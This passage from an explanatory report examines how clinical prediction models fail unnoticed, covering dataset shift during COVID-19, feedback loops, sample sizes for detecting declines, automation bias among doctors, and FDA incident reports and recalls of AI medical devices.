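| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Two weeks later, the hospitals had 1,504 alerts a day, and 23% of patients had an alert. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals and varied more at smaller ones.

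Part of the rise in that share came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which removed many fairly healthy people from the wards. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have had an alert, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would give a share of only 14%. Cancelled operations therefore cannot explain the whole rise to 21%, or any of the 410 additional alerts a day.

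Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study cannot show whether those additional alerts were wrong. Karandeep Singh, a co-author, offers two explanations in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The patients were sicker, so more of them may have warranted an alert, or the model may have become less accurate because COVID-19 was unlike the illnesses in its training data. The first would be mostly covariate shift and the second concept shift, and a count of alerts cannot distinguish between them.

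Even a correct alert might not have helped. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals designed many of their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, and COVID-19 is a viral disease. The wards were also too busy for staff to respond to every alert, so pausing the alerts was defensible whether or not the model had lost accuracy.

### When the codes change and the patients do not

In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the three kinds of shift in one hospital's records. They used 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019 in MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. For each of the 12 years, they trained models to predict death in hospital from a patient's characteristics, diagnoses and procedures, then tested each model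 on all 12 years.

About 2.9% of the admissions ended in death, and this share was stable over time, so the researchers found no prevalence shift. They did find covariate shift and concept shift. The years fell into two groups, before and after the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, two editions of the international system of diagnosis codes. Models generally did better on years from their own group. The switch raised the number of codes from about 13,000 to about 68,000. The researchers had merged the codes into a few dozen broad categories to reduce the effect of the switch, but the two groups still appeared.

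The concept shift in this study was therefore largely a change in how records were coded. Some diagnoses and procedures moved from one category to another, so the link between a category and the risk of death changed, even if the risk to any particular patient did not. A change in disease and a change in how clerks record it can both alter P(Y|X), but they need different remedies. A hospital can translate old codes into new ones, at least roughly, but it needs new outcome data to learn the effect of a new treatment.

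The dates are the weakest part of the study. To protect patients, MIMIC-IV gives only a three-year window for each admission, so the researchers' estimate of the year can be off by one. The break appears around 2014, although the new codes arrived in 2015. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates may have made the break look sharper than it was, but they reached the same main conclusions using the three-year windows instead.

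### Models that stay stable for years

Some models continue to perform well for years after training. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, studied models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals, with more than 370,000 cases in total. They trained the models on data up to 2017 at one hospital and 2018 at the other, then tested them on each later year up to 2021. None of the differences in AUC between years was statistically significant. For kidney injury at one hospital, for example, the AUC was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. The models also produced no surge of alerts during the pandemic.

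Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not for kidney injury. When the researchers weighed true alerts against false ones at the thresholds a doctor might use, they found no significant loss of benefit in any year. The conditions may have differed because the researchers identified kidney injury by clinical criteria that rely largely on blood tests, and the other two by diagnosis codes, which depend more on people's habits. Still, models for kidney injury can drift, as happened at the veterans' hospitals.

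Most of the study's authors worked for Dedalus HealthCare, whose models they were testing, and three or four years is short compared with the decade of the EuroSCORE study. They tested the models on stored records, so the results don't show what happens when doctors act on the alerts. But the results are a useful contrast to the American experience with COVID-19 and make it hard to argue that every model needs frequent retraining.

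Whether a model counts as stable also depends on how it is used. The Perth model's quarterly AUC never fell below 0.844 in six years without retraining. A hospital that used it only to decide which patients to assess first would have had little reason for concern, but a bed manager would have noticed the problem quite soon.

### When a model prevents what it predicts

A risk model can also make its own predictions wrong by prompting treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of sepsis, doctors treat all of them early, and only 20 develop it. The model may have been right that 40 would have fallen ill without early treatment, or the true risk may have been 20% and the treatment did nothing. The records look the same either way because, as Van Calster and colleagues note, nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention.

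If developers retrain the model on these records, it will estimate a 20% risk for similar patients. With an alert threshold of 30%, it will no longer flag them. Doctors will then stop giving these patients early treatment and, if the original model was right, the sepsis rate will return to 40 in every 100. The next retraining will then bring the alerts back.

Algorithmic integrity is harder to check when doctors act on a model's predictions. The score of 40% may still be a correct estimate of the risk if nobody acts on it, but a hospital that acts on every alert can't confirm this from its own outcomes. The problem affects models that predict something doctors can prevent. It largely doesn't affect models that look for fractures in X-rays, because treatment doesn't change whether the bone was broken when the technician took the X-ray.

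It may also explain part of what Kopanitsa found. The deterioration and sepsis warnings were both in live use, and both came to overestimate risk. Some of that apparent error could come from patients who did better because of the warnings.

In 2023, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated the effect of such feedback. They used the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The researchers varied how often doctors followed the models' advice and how well the resulting treatment worked, and they simulated three situations:

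- **Retraining a model after use.** Developers retrain a model for predicting death on records from a period when doctors were already acting on its predictions. One retraining cost it 9% to 39% in specificity, with sensitivity held at 90%. To keep catching the same share of deaths, a hospital would have to accept more false alarms.
- **Building a second model later.** A hospital uses a model for kidney injury, then builds one for death. Because kidney injury can lead to death, preventing it also saves some lives, and the records now contain patients with warning signs who survived. The new model lost 8% to 15% in specificity.
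- **Running two models at once.** Doctors act on predictions of both kidney injury and death. Each model reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%, because acting on one prediction makes the other out of date.

The ranges are wide because the results depend heavily on doctors' behaviour and on the treatment. If doctors ignore a model, or the treatment doesn't work, there is little feedback. Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will follow a model or how well the treatment will work. They simulated only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive care data, so their percentages may not apply to other kinds of model.

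Developers could leave treated patients out of the new training data, but most of these patients are high-risk, so the model would have few high-risk patients left to learn from. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals record which patients the predictions affected. Without that record, developers can't tell a patient who was never in danger from one who was saved because an alert led to treatment. With it, they could try to estimate the effect of treatment separately from the risk, which is difficult but possible.

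SPARRA is a score used in Scotland to predict a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes its fourth version. General practitioners could already see scores from the third version and may have acted on them, so the data for the fourth could have been missing some admissions that the third had helped to prevent. The developers treat this as a potential effect, and its size in real hospitals or clinics is still largely unknown.

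### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to people with late-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. People with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the wrong patients.

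Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 70 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40 survive that long with radiotherapy and 20 without it. If the hospital treats everyone, the model's AUC is 0.65. If it stops treating the fast group, 20 more people die, but the AUC rises to 0.75 because the difference between the two groups' survival rates is larger.

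A successful sepsis alert has the opposite effect. If 900 patients with a 5% risk are added to the 100 patients with a 40% risk, and nobody gets early treatment, the model has an AUC of 0.70. If early treatment prevents sepsis in 20 of the 100 high-risk patients, the AUC falls to 0.61, because the high-risk patients' outcomes are now closer to everyone else's. A hospital that judged both models by AUC would keep the one that led to 20 deaths and might switch off the one that prevented 20 cases of sepsis.

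Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple case. The model adds one yes-or-no feature to a decision that used to be the same for everyone, and the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors treat only patients with a good predicted outcome, and treatment never makes survival less likely, the AUC cannot fall after the model comes into use, whether patients end up better or worse off. They are worse off if everyone used to get an effective treatment, because some now go without it, and better off if nobody used to get it.

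They also prove that in this setting a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions. If 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the event before doctors use the model, and 40% still do after doctors have changed their treatment because of it, the new treatment has not changed how often the event happens. Poor calibration can also come from a broken data feed or an ageing formula, so hospitals should not welcome it, but they cannot interpret a change in calibration without knowing what doctors did with the scores.

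Self-fulfilling predictions can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to decide who may receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors do not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and that group might include people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO, even fewer of them survive, which seems to confirm the prediction. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's records will not show it, because none of them receives it. A model retrained on those records would still predict that few of them will survive.

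These examples are hypothetical, and the proofs assume a much simpler setting than a hospital ward. Van Amsterdam and colleagues still recommend judging such a model by its effect on treatment and patients' outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital could have discovered the harm by counting the patients still alive after six months, a number that fell from 110 to 90.

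## Why do these failures go unnoticed?

Comparing a few thousand of a model's predictions with the patients' outcomes would reveal most of the faults described so far. Doctors and nurses can rarely make that comparison because they see one patient at a time, and a single patient's outcome is very weak evidence about a model.

### One patient proves little

Babic and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from one patient whether a model has malfunctioned. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that outcome is consistent with the prediction, which also implied a 20% chance of no disease. But if the model gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated, and one could fairly call that a malfunction.

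The error in this example is large enough for ten patients to expose it. If the true risk were 80%, the chance that three or fewer of them would be ill is less than 1 in 1,000. But those ten patients may each have had a different doctor. Even a doctor who treats all ten would find a smaller error hard to see. If the model predicts a risk of 80% and the true risk is 70%, she would expect eight ill patients and typically find seven.

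Babic and colleagues describe how a program can give similar patients very different results, another fault that is invisible in a single case. They imagine a skin-cancer program that responds to the contrast between a mole and the skin around it, and so wrongly flags harmless moles more often in pale people. A dermatologist who examines one of these patients sees an ordinary false alarm. Someone has to compare patients with similar moles but different skin tones to find the pattern.

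### Outcomes that come late, never come or change

Checking predictions against outcomes requires waiting for the outcomes, which takes hours or days for sepsis but can take years for cancer screening. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) confirmed cancers from tissue samples, but counted a woman as free of cancer only after two years of normal follow-up. A clinic using the same standard would have to wait two years to finish counting the cancers its software missed this month.

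Some outcomes never reach the records because doctors tend to test the patients a model flags and leave most of the others untested. Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 patients who have a disease, and doctors test all 80 but only 2 of the 20 it missed. The hospital then has 82 confirmed cases, 80 of them flagged, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 98% when it is really 80%.

If the model gets worse and flags only 60 of the 100, and doctors still test one in ten of those it misses, the hospital will have 64 confirmed cases, 60 of them flagged, for an apparent sensitivity of 94%. Sensitivity has fallen by 20 percentage points but appears to have fallen by only 4. The disease also seems to have become rarer, because confirmed cases have dropped from 82 to 64. In practice, some of the missed patients will get sicker and come back, which corrects the records a little, unless they go to a different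 hospital.

Babic and colleagues compare unreported problems to crimes that lead to no arrest. Police records contain arrests, which may not match the crimes committed, and hospital records similarly contain diagnoses, which may not match the diseases patients have.

Treatment distorts the figures in the opposite direction. If the model flags 80 of 100 patients who are about to develop sepsis, and early treatment prevents it in 40 of those 80, the records will show 40 flagged cases and 20 missed ones. The model's sensitivity then appears to be 67% instead of 80%. A hospital may have both untested patients and successful treatment, and it can't correct for either without knowing how large each effect is.

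### Nothing to see when an alert is missing

When a model misses a sick patient, the screen looks the same as it does for a healthy one. The thyroid alert for patients on amiodarone at Brigham and Women's Hospital failed in this way for more than three years.

Staff can also have good reason to trust the absence of an alert. Epic's first sepsis model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases in the Michigan test. Yet a nurse there who assumed that a patient without an alert did not have sepsis would have been right about 95% of the time, because most patients do not have sepsis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, notes that the model was in routine use without anyone recognising how poorly it performed. He adds that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge calibration across a population.

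### How many patients it takes to detect a decline

A hospital that does collect outcomes may still overlook a decline that affects only some patients, as Liu and colleagues warn. Suppose one in ten patients with a disease is over 90, and the model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 50% in this group but stays at 90% for everyone else. Overall sensitivity falls only to 86%, a drop that is easy to dismiss as chance.

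Chance is a serious problem even when a decline affects everyone. Suppose a model's sensitivity was 90% at validation and is now 80%. The hospital wants an 80% probability of detecting this fall (the test's power), and accepts a 5% probability of a false finding if nothing has changed (a two-sided test at the 5% level). The usual normal approximation for comparing one proportion with a fixed value gives the number of confirmed cases it needs:

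n = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 86

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Among 86 cases, the model would miss about 9 if it still had its old sensitivity and about 17 if its sensitivity had declined. The hospital would conclude that sensitivity had declined if the model missed 15 or more. The approximation is slightly optimistic with so few cases, and the hospital would still fail to detect the decline about one time in five.

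Only patients who have the disease count towards the 86. If 2% of patients have it, the hospital needs about 4,300 patients with known outcomes. At 50 patients a day, that takes 86 days, plus the wait for the last outcomes. During those 86 days, the model will miss about nine more patients than it would have at its old sensitivity.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the hospital knows the old sensitivity exactly and that sensitivity has fallen by a fairly large amount. The table shows the results without these assumptions, again with 50 patients a day and a prevalence of 2%.

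| Fall in sensitivity | Compared with | Confirmed cases needed | Patients | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | A known value of 90% | 86 | 4,300 | 86 |
| 90% to 85% | A known value of 90% | 316 | 15,800 | 316 |
| 90% to 80% | The hospital's own earlier cases | 199 before and 199 after | 19,900 | 398 |

Failures take even longer to notice when the disease is rarer. Sossavi and colleagues use a prevalence of 0.6% to represent ordinary breast screening, and at that rate a service would have to screen about 14,300 women to find 86 cancers.

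A hospital can detect a failure much sooner by checking the affected group separately. In the example of the patients over 90, a hospital that checked only overall sensitivity would need about 480 confirmed cases to detect the fall from 90% to 86%. If it checked patients over 90 separately, it would need only ten confirmed cases in that group, because sensitivity there fell from 90% to 50%. It would reach those ten after about 100 confirmed cases overall. But someone has to think of checking that group, and a hospital that checks dozens of groups will find some that look bad by chance.

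### When doctors follow wrong output

A doctor who examines the patient or looks at the scan could catch a wrong output without waiting months for statistics. Researchers test how often this happens by giving doctors output that the researchers know is wrong. In many of these experiments, doctors show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

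In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested how readers perform when software misses a cancer. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 sets of mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same sets with a commercial program that marks suspicious areas. On the cancers the program failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed they also looked at these cases less often and for less time.

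So the program's mistakes led readers to miss cancers that they would probably have found on their own. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal, because there were only ten readers and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But this kind of error matters most for silent degradation, since a program that becomes less sensitive leaves more cancers unmarked.

Doctors also follow wrong diagnoses from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.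 These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, so the effect on the three with errors was probably larger.

The course evidently did not fully protect these doctors. It may have helped a little, but as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with.

Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real product's would be, so the experiment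 shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists but not how often this happens in clinics.

### Explanations and warnings

An explanation should help, because it gives the doctor something to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites sources for its answers. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

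In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so doctors who were already unsure may have judged the sources more favorably. Still, citations that looked convincing seem to have made wrong advice harder to resist.

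Visual explanations have not stopped incorrect AI advice from misleading people. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, participants saw the AI's result and a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image influenced that result. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students.

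Those figures also suggest why people keep relying on a model that is getting worse. If the gains and losses stayed the same, the feedback would improve participants' average accuracy until the AI was wrong in almost three quarters of cases. Following such a model is sensible on average, so people have little reason to stop when its error rate rises from 10% to 20%.

The results for warnings are more encouraging. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating supplied by three other language models. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points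 higher, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), and the trial can't separate the effect of the general information from that of the traffic light.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI in experiments with invented diseases and tissue samples. The invented setting kept participants' prior knowledge from affecting the results, but doctors have prior knowledge, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

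A general warning is only as accurate as the information it is based on. If a label gives a sensitivity of 90%, doctors will still be reassured by it after the sensitivity has fallen to 80%. The traffic light rates each case separately, so it could in principle respond to new errors, but language models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and rate it green.

### When doctors catch errors

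Doctors are quite good at rejecting obviously dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, then saw what they believed were an AI's recommendations. They stopped 83% of the unsafe ones, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. When the nurse followed a script to argue for the unsafe dose, the doctors were persuaded to change theirs only 5% of the time.

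The study's conditions made unsafe recommendations easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extremely high or low, nobody was in a hurry, and each doctor had to choose a dose before seeing the recommendation. The researchers had told the doctors that the AI had done well on past data but had not yet been tested prospectively. Eye-tracking showed that the doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the explanations or go back to the chart or monitor. They seem to have recognised the danger from the dose itself. An error such as a sepsis risk of 12% that should have been 30% would not stand out in the same way.

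The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 1% of a system's recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, then out of every 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 8 unsafe ones and 287 safe ones. A reviewer would have a hard time finding the 8 unsafe recommendations among all those stopped.

In screening, too, people can be more sceptical of software than of colleagues. Sossavi and colleagues asked four radiologists to check first readings of mammograms from 220 women. Some readings came from other radiologists and some from a commercial AI. The odds that the second reader would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI. When second readers knew that the AI had done the first reading, they corrected errors in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they did not know.

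However, most of the advantage came from correcting false positives. Across all first readings, human and AI, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). With so few missed cancers, the difference could be chance, but it makes sense because only false alarms come with a box around the area to check. Scepticism also led second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly.

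Sometimes doctors agree with a wrong output because they would have made the same mistake themselves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings by pathologists who used it. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and in the other 12 the pathologist changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one. Automation bias was therefore rarer than the 93 matches suggest, but human review was still a weak safeguard for these cases. The AI's errors often coincided with the pathologists', whereas Liu and colleagues expect software and people to make different kinds of errors, which would make each a useful check on the other.

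None of this means that doctors are generally worse off with AI. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, described by Sánchez, AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists, with the same specificity. But the trial tested a program that was working well, so it could not show how radiologists would cope if the program got worse.

They might also cope less well after years of using it. Sánchez discusses a study of 19 doctors in Poland who look for precancerous growths during colonoscopy. In procedures without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients during the three months before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% during the three months after. This is one before-and-after study, so differences in the patients or the season may explain the drop. If the doctors had lost some skill or vigilance, they would be less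 likely to notice what the software missed.

### Too many alerts and too few

The strongest evidence that staff can notice a failing model comes from the University of Michigan, where nurses complained about excess sepsis alerts at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, though they had noticed the extra work rather than a loss of accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted the alerts and confirmed that the hospital paused them just as they were rising.

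The hospital described earlier sees 50 patients a day, one of whom has the disease. If its model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, it produces about 5.8 alerts a day, of which 0.9 are true and 4.9 are false. If specificity falls to 80%, there will be 10.7 alerts a day, and staff will probably complain within a week or two. If sensitivity falls to 80% instead, there will be 5.7 alerts a day, which means that one patient with the disease is missed every ten days who would previously have triggered an alert.

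This is consistent with what happened at Brigham and Women's, where faults that added alerts lasted days or weeks and faults that removed them lasted years. But excess alerts can also persist if they have been there from the start or if staff have adapted to them. Babic and colleagues give the example of a triage tool that doctors find useless and may ignore. Anyone using it is unlikely to report a malfunction, because people do not ordinarily think of uselessness as something to report. Once doctors ignore the alerts, they are also less likely to notice if the alerts get worse.

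A hospital that adjusts its model only when staff complain can end up missing more true cases. Staff will mostly complain about false alerts, and the easiest remedy is to raise the alert threshold. That removes false alerts along with some true ones, and few people will complain about the lost true alerts because they never see them.

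## What do incident reports and recalls show, and what do they miss?

When someone in the United States notices a fault in a medical device, a report may reach MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's public database of adverse events. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as dangerous malfunctions. Doctors, nurses and patients may also send reports voluntarily.

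Many of the MAUDE reports on devices that use machine learning describe conventional device failures, such as a machine that stops in the middle of a scan. Either models seldom fail in practice, or they fail in ways that seldom lead to a report. The reports alone don't show which is true, but recalls provide some clues.

### One X-ray machine and 184 reports

Babic and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of MAUDE reports from January 2015 to October 2021. The researchers started with 508 devices from published lists of AI devices and kept only those whose approval documents or marketing material confirmed that they used AI. They found 266 reports involving 25 devices, and manufacturers had submitted 241 of those reports.

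The researchers attributed 82% of the reports (218) to data input. Few of these resembled the broken laboratory feeds described earlier. In 203, the device captured no data at all, mostly because of mechanical and similar failures. X-ray arms moved by themselves, parts broke off and machines failed to switch on. The other 15 involved faulty data, such as scans with missing edges.

One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. It counts as a machine-learning device because some of its software uses machine learning, but a report that its arm moved by itself provides no evidence about that software.

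The researchers classified 25 reports, or 9%, as algorithm errors, in which the software processed its data and gave a wrong or inaccurate result. If none of these came from the mammography machine, excluding that machine's reports would raise the share to 30% of the remaining 82.

Problems with how people used the devices made up 7% of the reports, but they were about four times as likely as device problems to involve harm (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Patients came to harm in 10 of the 18 use problems and 33 of the 248 device problems. In five cases, people having a heart attack got a "normal sinus rhythm" reading from a consumer heart monitor. The monitor detects irregular rhythms and cannot detect heart attacks, so the reading may well have been correct. One of the five delayed seeking care because of the reading.

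The fourfold difference probably exaggerates the danger of misuse. Manufacturers have to report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody gets hurt, but they may never hear about a user's mistake that hurts nobody. The database would then be missing more of the harmless mistakes than of the harmless malfunctions.

### 943 reports with no location

Babic and colleagues covered a longer period, from 2010 to 2023, and found 943 reports on AI devices. Manufacturers and other reporters classified 857 of these (91%) as malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI. Another 84 reports were of injuries and two were of deaths. For both deaths, the reporter gave no indication that the device was involved.

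The reports were highly concentrated in a few devices, though the exact degree is unclear. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. In their table, which sorts the 943 reports by type of device, the four largest types account for only 776, or 82%. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and the table is safer to use because its rows add up to the total.

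The two largest types made up 63% of the reports. One, a laboratory system that identifies microbes by comparing a sample with known profiles, had 319 reports, mostly about misidentified microbes. The other, a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, had 275, mainly about wrong readings. So most of these reports seem to concern wrong output, unlike those about the mammography machine. Part of the difference comes from which products each analysis counted as AI. The earlier analysis left out blood glucose meters because their approval documents showed no sign of machine learning.

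Reports of wrong output do reach MAUDE, but mostly when one person can tell that a single result is wrong. A laboratory can identify a microbe by another method, and a person with diabetes can repeat a glucose test with a fresh strip. A doctor has no such check for one patient's sepsis score.

The cause of an error is often harder to establish than the error itself. One person used the glucose monitor with expired test strips, yet the report counts as a malfunction. In January 2019, a patient got a negative result from HeartFlow, software that uses a CT scan to estimate blood flow through the heart's arteries. After the patient developed serious chest pain, doctors found that the result was a false negative. The company traced it to an analyst's mistake, and Babic and colleagues therefore consider "injury" the wrong label. But the FDA's rules include user error among the possible factors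 in a reportable event, so the label seems defensible, even though researchers can't use it to determine whether the software was at fault.

The reports also lack basic facts. The field for the event's location was blank or read "no information" in all 943 reports. The date was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% of reports for medical devices in general. The reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13% for devices in general.

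These gaps matter more for a model than for a pump. Tracing the mammography program Mia's problem to a software upgrade required knowing which machine had produced each image and when. If reports give no place or date, readers cannot tell whether ten of them came from one hospital with a new scanner.

Incident reports often contain too little information to tell whether AI was involved in the problem. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) describes a review of 429 reports on AI devices. The reviewers judged 108 (25%) to be potentially related to AI and couldn't decide on another 148 (34%) because the reports had too little information. Even if they were right about all the others, the true share could be anywhere from 25% to 60%.

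### The TruDi Navigation System

Reuters wrote in February 2026 that reports about the TruDi Navigation System increased after its manufacturer added AI. Surgeons use TruDi during sinus operations to confirm where their instruments are inside the patient's head. When Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the system would use machine learning, TruDi had been on the market for about three years and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these unconfirmed reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

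Most of the injury reports allege that the system misled surgeons about where their instruments were. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries, and one of the lawsuits claims that the product was "arguably safer" before the change. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

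Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits, which are continuing. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and any alleged injury.

The increase is large, from about 3 reports a year to about 25, but it could have several causes. If, hypothetically, surgeons used TruDi in 2,000 operations a year before the change and 20,000 a year afterwards, the rate would have been about 1.3 reports per 1,000 operations in both periods. Without the real operation counts, nobody can calculate whether operations with TruDi became more dangerous. News of injuries and lawsuits can also prompt people to report problems they would once have ignored.

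The location errors may not come from the AI either. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. Tracking an instrument is a separate task that a navigation system has to do with or without AI, so a mistake about an instrument's position could come from an older part of the system. It could also come from the new software if it changed how the system displays the anatomy around the instrument. MAUDE reports do not contain enough information to decide between these explanations.

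### What recalls add

A recall is usually better evidence of a fault than an incident report, because the manufacturer has normally accepted that something needs fixing. FDA rules define a recall as the removal or correction of a product that violates the law, so a hospital may keep using a recalled device after a software fix.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). The recall rate was 12.1% (29 of 239) for devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% (14 of 664) for standalone software. After adjustment for other characteristics, combining software with hardware was still the factor most strongly associated with recall.

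The researchers also looked for warning signs in MAUDE and in safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. They found neither a report nor a notice for 22 of the 43 devices that were later recalled, though they matched records by device and manufacturer name and may have missed some.

Ren and colleagues conclude that devices with no public information about clinical studies have a higher risk of recall. Manufacturers had recalled 7.2% of these devices, compared with 2.6% of those with a published clinical performance study. After adjustment, the recall rate was 39% higher for devices without this information (hazard ratio 1.39), but the 95% credible interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52. The data are therefore compatible with a slightly lower risk, no difference or more than triple the risk.

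The researchers still count this as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. A 95% interval entirely above 1 would require a probability of at least 97.5%. However, they also adjusted for problems reported after release, which would hide part of the effect of poor testing if poor testing leads to recalls by causing such problems.

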